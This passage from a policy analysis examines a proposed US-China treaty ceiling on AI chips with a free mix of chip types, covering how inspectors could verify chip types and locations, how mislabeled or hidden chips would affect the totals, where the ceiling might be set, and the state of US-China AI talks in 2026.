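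A replaced chip should count toward the ceiling until it is destroyed. A side at its ceiling would then have to destroy old chips before installing new ones, nearly nine H100s for each Rubin. This would leave it short of computing power until the new chips are running, but a looser rule would let it run both generations at once.

Article XI of SALT II dealt with the same problem by setting deadlines. After the treaty took effect, each side would have had three months to dismantle surplus bombers, four for ICBM launchers and six for submarine launchers. A chip treaty could allow a three-month overlap but limit it to a tenth of the fleet at a time, so that no state would exceed its ceiling by more than 10%.

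Ordinary breakdowns would add little to this work. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 450 chips a year would need replacing in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, and about 3,000 in a fleet of 669,000 H20s. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Huawei's chips.

### What each method reveals about types

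#### Production monitoring

The notes to a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, recommend monitoring the factories that make HBM and processors, and the packaging, testing and server assembly that follow. If countries can mix chips freely, the packaging plant matters most, because an inspector counting processors at the chip factory could not tell whether one would become a 950PR or a 950DT, or whether another would become an H100 or an H200.

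The notes suggest recognising AI chips by their large HBM capacity, among other features. This method would miss chips with other kinds of memory, such as the RTX PRO 5500, and probably the 950PR. Production monitoring would not count chips made before it began. In China, it would require foreign inspectors inside SMIC and CXMT.

#### Registries

A registry gives every chip an identity number and records its type, owner and location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, compares a registry that tracks chips from fabrication to destruction with inspectors' accounts of nuclear material, and describes it as feasible in the near term. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips throughout their lives, though they expect existing chips to be a challenge.

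Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten identify the owning company for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is about 7% of what the five largest American owners hold, but more than half of the estimated stock inside China. These chips are probably spread over many countries, but American negotiators would have to consider that many could be in China.

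#### Inspections

On site, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the registry, but a match doesn't prove that the equipment is genuine. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that had the right labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works.

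A free mix would also require running a short program on the chip to measure its processing speed and memory bandwidth. That would distinguish a 950PR from a 950DT in minutes, provided the inspectors controlled the software and the owner could not slow the chip down.

Many AI chips can also prove their identity with a secret key that the maker built in. This works well when the inspector trusts the maker, but the United States would have little reason to trust Huawei's keys, and China would have little reason to trust Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main obstacles to relying on security features inside chips.

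Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. Their proposal uses American embassies as the collection sites, but a treaty would need sites that both sides accept. A submitted chip would be the best evidence of its type because a laboratory could take it apart.

Other methods reveal a chip's location but not its type. For example, a chip can answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Nvidia is building such a system. This method does not work on chips in storage, and an owner can distort the delays by changing the route the signals take.

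#### Power and satellites

Electricity use is a poor guide to which chips a fleet contains. A meter would give the same reading for a building full of Huawei's 950PR cards as for one full of H200 cards, although the H200s would have about twice the TPP. Power readings are more useful for checking whether known chips are doing the work their owner declared, but Baker and colleagues expect sizeable errors even there, especially with one sensor per rack instead of one per chip.

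Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reveal data centre buildings down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because a site that size needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A site of about 1 megawatt can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of about 100 kilowatts fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One test of automated image analysis found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. If a state hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

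### Hiding weak chips and strong ones

A state could hide a given amount of processing power more easily in stronger chips. To conceal 1% of a 1.58 billion TPP ceiling, it would have to hide about 113 Rubins, which fit in two racks, or about 1,975 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which fill 31 Huawei racks. The Huawei chips would also need more electricity, floor space, deliveries and staff, all of which give inspectors or whistleblowers more chances to notice them.

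The table shows how the same gap in a verification method would hide different amounts of processing power, in H100-equivalents. It assumes that Huawei's chips deliver half as much TPP per watt as an H100, and that a Rubin draws three times as much power as an H100.

| Gap in verification | If the chips are 950DTs | If the chips are Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips missing from the registry | 51 | 885 |
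| 1,000 chips leave a packaging plant uncounted | 510 | 8,850 |
| One site just under 10 megawatts, too small for satellites | about 5,000 | about 30,000 |
| A 5% error in power readings at a 100-megawatt site | about 2,500 | about 15,000 |

To give the same assurance, the United States would therefore need to account for its chips more exactly than China would. The problem would grow as chips improve, since each new generation can do more computation in a building of the same size. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly for this reason and partly because a developer could spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues would go further and bring existing chips together in monitored facilities, which would also make their types easier to check.

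Weak chips are easier to scatter, however. A state that only wants to run models can split its fleet among hundreds of sites, each too small to stand out from the air. A registry and random inspections would matter more for such a fleet than satellites.

### When a tenth of the labels are wrong

Inspectors might know exactly how many chips a state has and still be wrong about some of the types. Take the invented fleet of 250 W chips, each with 4 units of processing and 1.5 of bandwidth. Suppose that a tenth of them are really M chips, with 2 units of processing and 10 of bandwidth:

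unseen bandwidth = number of chips × share mislabelled × difference in bandwidth per chip

= 250 × 0.1 × (10 − 1.5) = 212.5

With a tenth of the labels wrong, the fleet would have 587.5 units of bandwidth, 57% more than the declared 375. Its processing would be 950 units, below the declared 1,000, so a check on processing alone would suggest that the state was staying below its declared total.

The same mislabeling would not help the owner of a strong fleet. If ten of 100 chips declared as S were really M, the fleet's bandwidth would stay at 1,000 and its processing would fall. A weak fleet is also a better place to hide strong chips. If a tenth of the W chips were really S, the fleet would gain the same 212.5 units of bandwidth and exceed the processing ceiling by 15%.

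With real chips the error would usually be smaller. If a tenth of 197,500 declared 950PRs were actually 950DTs, about 47 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth would go uncounted, or 15% of the declared total. Their TPP would not change, because the two chips have the same processor.

Inspectors could catch errors like these by testing a small random sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips have false labels, testing 22 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, and testing 44 gives a 99% chance. The size of the fleet hardly matters. To have a 90% chance of catching a state that had hidden 5% of the 950PR fleet's bandwidth, inspectors would need to test about 68 chips out of 197,500. They would have to choose the chips themselves and reach them before the owner could swap any. Sampling would also not detect chips that are missing from the list.

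The accuracy inspectors need depends on how tight the bandwidth limit is. With a limit of 800 petabytes a second, a state could pass off a full fleet of 950DTs as 950PRs and still stay under the limit, because the fleet has only 790. With a limit of 500, it would exceed the limit once about 39% of the labels were false. With a limit just above the 316 that a fleet of 950PRs has, a few hundred false labels could put it over.

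## Arguments for and against the clause in a US-China agreement

Counting two unlike fleets would take a lot of work, and negotiators would take it on only if freedom to mix solved a problem that simpler limits do not. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Each side will refuse limits that dictate the design of its chips.
2. The two fleets are too different for parity item by item.
3. The two sides can agree on a common unit for adding up their chips.
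4. A few sublimits can close the gaps that the common unit leaves.

If all four are true, one ceiling with a free mix is the kind of chip limit both countries are most likely to accept. This assumes that both want a ceiling on chips and can agree on its level.

### Limits on chip design

The Soviet refusal of 1974 is the best historical evidence that states resist design limits, but Moscow accepted SALT II's detailed sublimits five years later. States also tend to object only to limits that bind them. A ban on chips with a TPP above 8,000 would cover Nvidia's H200, B300 and Rubin but neither version of Huawei's Ascend 950, so Beijing might well propose one.

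The premise holds in a narrower form. Both countries must agree to a treaty, and a design limit strict enough to matter would usually burden one much more than the other. The more burdened country would refuse it. A cap at the level of the strongest existing chip would ban nothing today, but it would constrain Nvidia first.

A harder problem is that the American government currently resists most limits on AI. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. If Washington rejects every limit, the freedom to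 choose its own chips will not persuade it to accept a ceiling.

A supporter could answer that the clause is meant for later, when both governments want a limit and have to find an acceptable form quickly. Scher and colleagues defend their draft treaty this way. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon, but they want a text ready when leaders decide to act.

### How unlike the fleets are

Item-by-item parity would give each country the same number of each type of chip. The two countries' fleets differ less than their newest chips do. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, legal and smuggled imports make up about half of the computing power inside China, and most of the imported chips are Nvidia's.

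The difference is growing, though. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would raise the share of Chinese-designed chips to about two thirds if imports stayed small, and so far they have. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

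Instead of parity and a free mix, a treaty could set unequal totals that offset each other, as one of the American options in 1974 did, with more processing power for the United States and more memory for China. That would suit the present fleets, but negotiators would have to guess how large the offset should be for the whole life of the treaty. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's ratios of processing power to memory to more than triple between 2026 and 2028. An offset that was fair at signing could be badly wrong two years later, whereas under a free mix each side could adjust its own fleet.

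### A common unit

TPP is the obvious common unit, because American export law already uses it and anyone can calculate it for any maker's chip. The main American objection would be that equal TPP totals favour China. By the makers' ratings, one B200 has as much TPP as 5.6 of Huawei's 950DT chips, but in DeepSeek's tests, about 2.1 950DTs generated as much text as one B200 under a typical load. If the United States filled its ceiling with B200s and China filled the same ceiling with 950DTs, the Chinese fleet would generate about 2.7 times as much text (5.6 ÷ 2.1).

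The same distortion would affect a treaty that preserved an American lead. Suppose the United States had a ceiling nine times as high as China's:

lead in text generation = 9 × 2.1 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 3.4

In pre-training, where 3 to 5.6 of the Huawei chips replace one B200, the lead would be between about 5 to 1 and 9 to 1.

However, governments can accept an inaccurate unit. Both governments signed START even though it undercounted the weapons on some bombers. An error that grows every year, as TPP's does for agentic work by Li's estimates, is harder to accept. The parties would therefore need a way to revise the unit without renegotiating the treaty. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows for this by letting the parties change the numerical thresholds after it takes effect.

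### Closing the remaining gaps

The most important sublimit would be a cap on total memory bandwidth, which could remove most of China's advantage in generating text. For example, under a ceiling of 1.58 billion TPP and a bandwidth cap of 335 petabytes a second, the United States could hold about 42,000 B200s and China about 84,000 950DTs. Their text output would differ by only about 5%.

China would be using only about a third of its processing allowance, and its fleet would have between a third and two thirds of the American fleet's capacity for pre-training. It could regain processing power by choosing the 950PR, but that chip has less bandwidth, so the fleet would generate less text. With the B200 and the 950DT, no pair of totals could make the fleets equal at both pre-training and generating text, because the exchange rates differ. Negotiators would have to choose which of the two gaps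 to accept.

Sublimits on chips also don't restrict improvements in software. Scher and colleagues point out that a model trained with a given number of operations becomes more capable as algorithms and data improve, so their draft would also restrict some AI research. A supporter of the clause could reply that better software helps both fleets, and that a ceiling still limits how much each country can do with it. That is a good reply if the purpose is to keep the two countries in balance, but it doesn't answer the concern that one of them could train a dangerous model.

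### Positions on an equal total

Writers on American policy disagree about whether the two countries should have equal computing power at all. Phillips-Robins and Tan, in an April 2026 AI Frontiers article, want export rules to protect the American lead in total computing power. Under their proposal, Washington would approve exports only of chips about as good as the best China mass-produces, and would limit the number sold to keep the lead at around 8 or 9 to 1. They argue that more computing power supports more research at home, lets American companies serve more customers, and gives the US government more influence over how AI develops. They also warn that large numbers of older chips could run military systems, intelligence analysis and industrial robots.

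John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, wants a stricter version that would stop exports whenever the American lead fell below 10 to 1.

These rules are very sensitive to the estimate of China's fleet. Estimates for the end of 2025 that count only chips inside China put the American lead at about 7.8 to 1, so neither rule would have allowed any exports. Adding the expected 2026 output of Nvidia and Huawei brings the American fleet to about 30 million H100-equivalents and the Chinese fleet to about 2.7 million. Moolenaar's rule would then allow exports of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and an 8 to 1 target would allow about 1 million.

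Both rules exclude an equal ceiling but allow a free mix. A treaty could set the United States' total eight times as high as China's and still let each side choose its own chips.

Goldstein and Salib wrote *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. They argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. An equal ceiling would formally address this objection, but whether it did so in practice would depend on whether China could get enough chips to reach the ceiling.

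Scher and colleagues are less concerned with the balance between the two countries. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². They concede that this gives up the American lead in AI, but consider the loss worth it because they think the alternative is a race that could end in human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. For their purpose, the mix of chips matters mainly because inspectors have to find the chips and check how they are used.

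Chinese officials have talked about fairness and access, not about numbers of chips. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted a "fair and equitable" system for governing AI, with the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

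These statements do not mention ceilings, but they fit poorly with a permanent American lead of 8 to 1. They also suggest that Beijing would bring up access to chips in any talks about totals. A ceiling agreed between only two countries would also fit poorly with Beijing's preference for the United Nations.

### The level of the ceiling

The two fleets differ so much in size that an equal ceiling would cause problems at any starting level. The table compares four levels with the fleets at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that no chips wear out and that China adds 1 million H100-equivalents a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei could make in 2028 using only Chinese memory.

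| Equal ceiling (H100-equivalents) | Reason for the level | American fleet | Chinese fleet | Years for China to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | China's fleet in 2025 | Cut by 87% | No growth | 0 |
| 5 million | Same proportional change for both | Cut by 64% | Grow 2.8 times | 3 |
| 14 million | Largest American owners in 2025 | No cut | Grow 7.8 times | 12 |
| 30 million | The same owners by the end of 2026 | Room to double | Grow 17 times | 28 |

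At the lower ceiling levels, American companies would have to scrap most of their chips. At the higher levels, the treaty would permit a very large Chinese build-up. Chinese planners might treat the ceiling as a target, and companies seeking state money for new factories could cite the unused allowance.

Experience with nuclear ceilings suggests that states do not always build up to them. Russia stayed well below New START's limit on missiles and bombers. A treaty would also do little to encourage China to expand its chip production, which is already growing as fast as its memory supply allows. A ceiling of 14 million might change nothing for a decade.

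Imports could change that far sooner. If a treaty gave China the right to 14 million H100-equivalents, Beijing would have a strong argument for buying the chips it could not make, and it would probably ask Washington to relax export controls as part of the deal. Approving every chip that the January 2026 export rule allows, about 2.3 million H200-equivalents by CNAS's estimate, would alone take the fleet in China from 1.8 million to 4.1 million. The objection that an equal ceiling would lead to a build-up is therefore weak if export controls stay in place but strong if the treaty removes them.

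Negotiators could let the two totals start unequal and converge over time, as Ford proposed for missiles at Vladivostok. China's total might start at 3.3 million, against 30 million for the United States, and rise by 1 million a year. Reaching equality would then take about 27 years, which Beijing could reasonably regard as permanent second place. A faster timetable would require the United States to cut its total or supply China with chips, or China to produce much more memory.

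### Limits on models instead of chips

Another objection is that counting chips only indirectly limits what people worry about, which is what the most capable models can do. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

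They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

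That is the same problem as concentration under a chip ceiling. A perplexity limit might also affect the two countries differently. Reinforcement learning suits weak, scattered chips better than pre-training does, so a rule that moved work towards reinforcement learning would probably help the country with more of those chips.

If governments could measure and limit models reliably, the mix of chips would matter much less, and they might not need a ceiling at all. A chip ceiling still covers two gaps in a limit on model capability. A trained model is a file that a developer can keep secret, while the data centre that trained it is much harder to hide, so inspectors checking that no one had trained a forbidden model would still need to know where the chips were. Such a limit also does not restrict how many copies each country runs, so two countries could both obey it while one had ten times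 as many AI agents at work.

### Talks in 2026

The two governments have come closer to discussing AI models than chips. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held the first session in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

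Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. They published almost matching texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and Beijing said "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the countries more durable.

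Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

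Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua also reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a relationship of "strategic stability". Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Chips and export controls remained in dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

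It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Neither government appears to have announced that it did, and Abiri (2026) still described it as due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column published on 24 November in the Chinese magazine Caixin. Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still unsettled.
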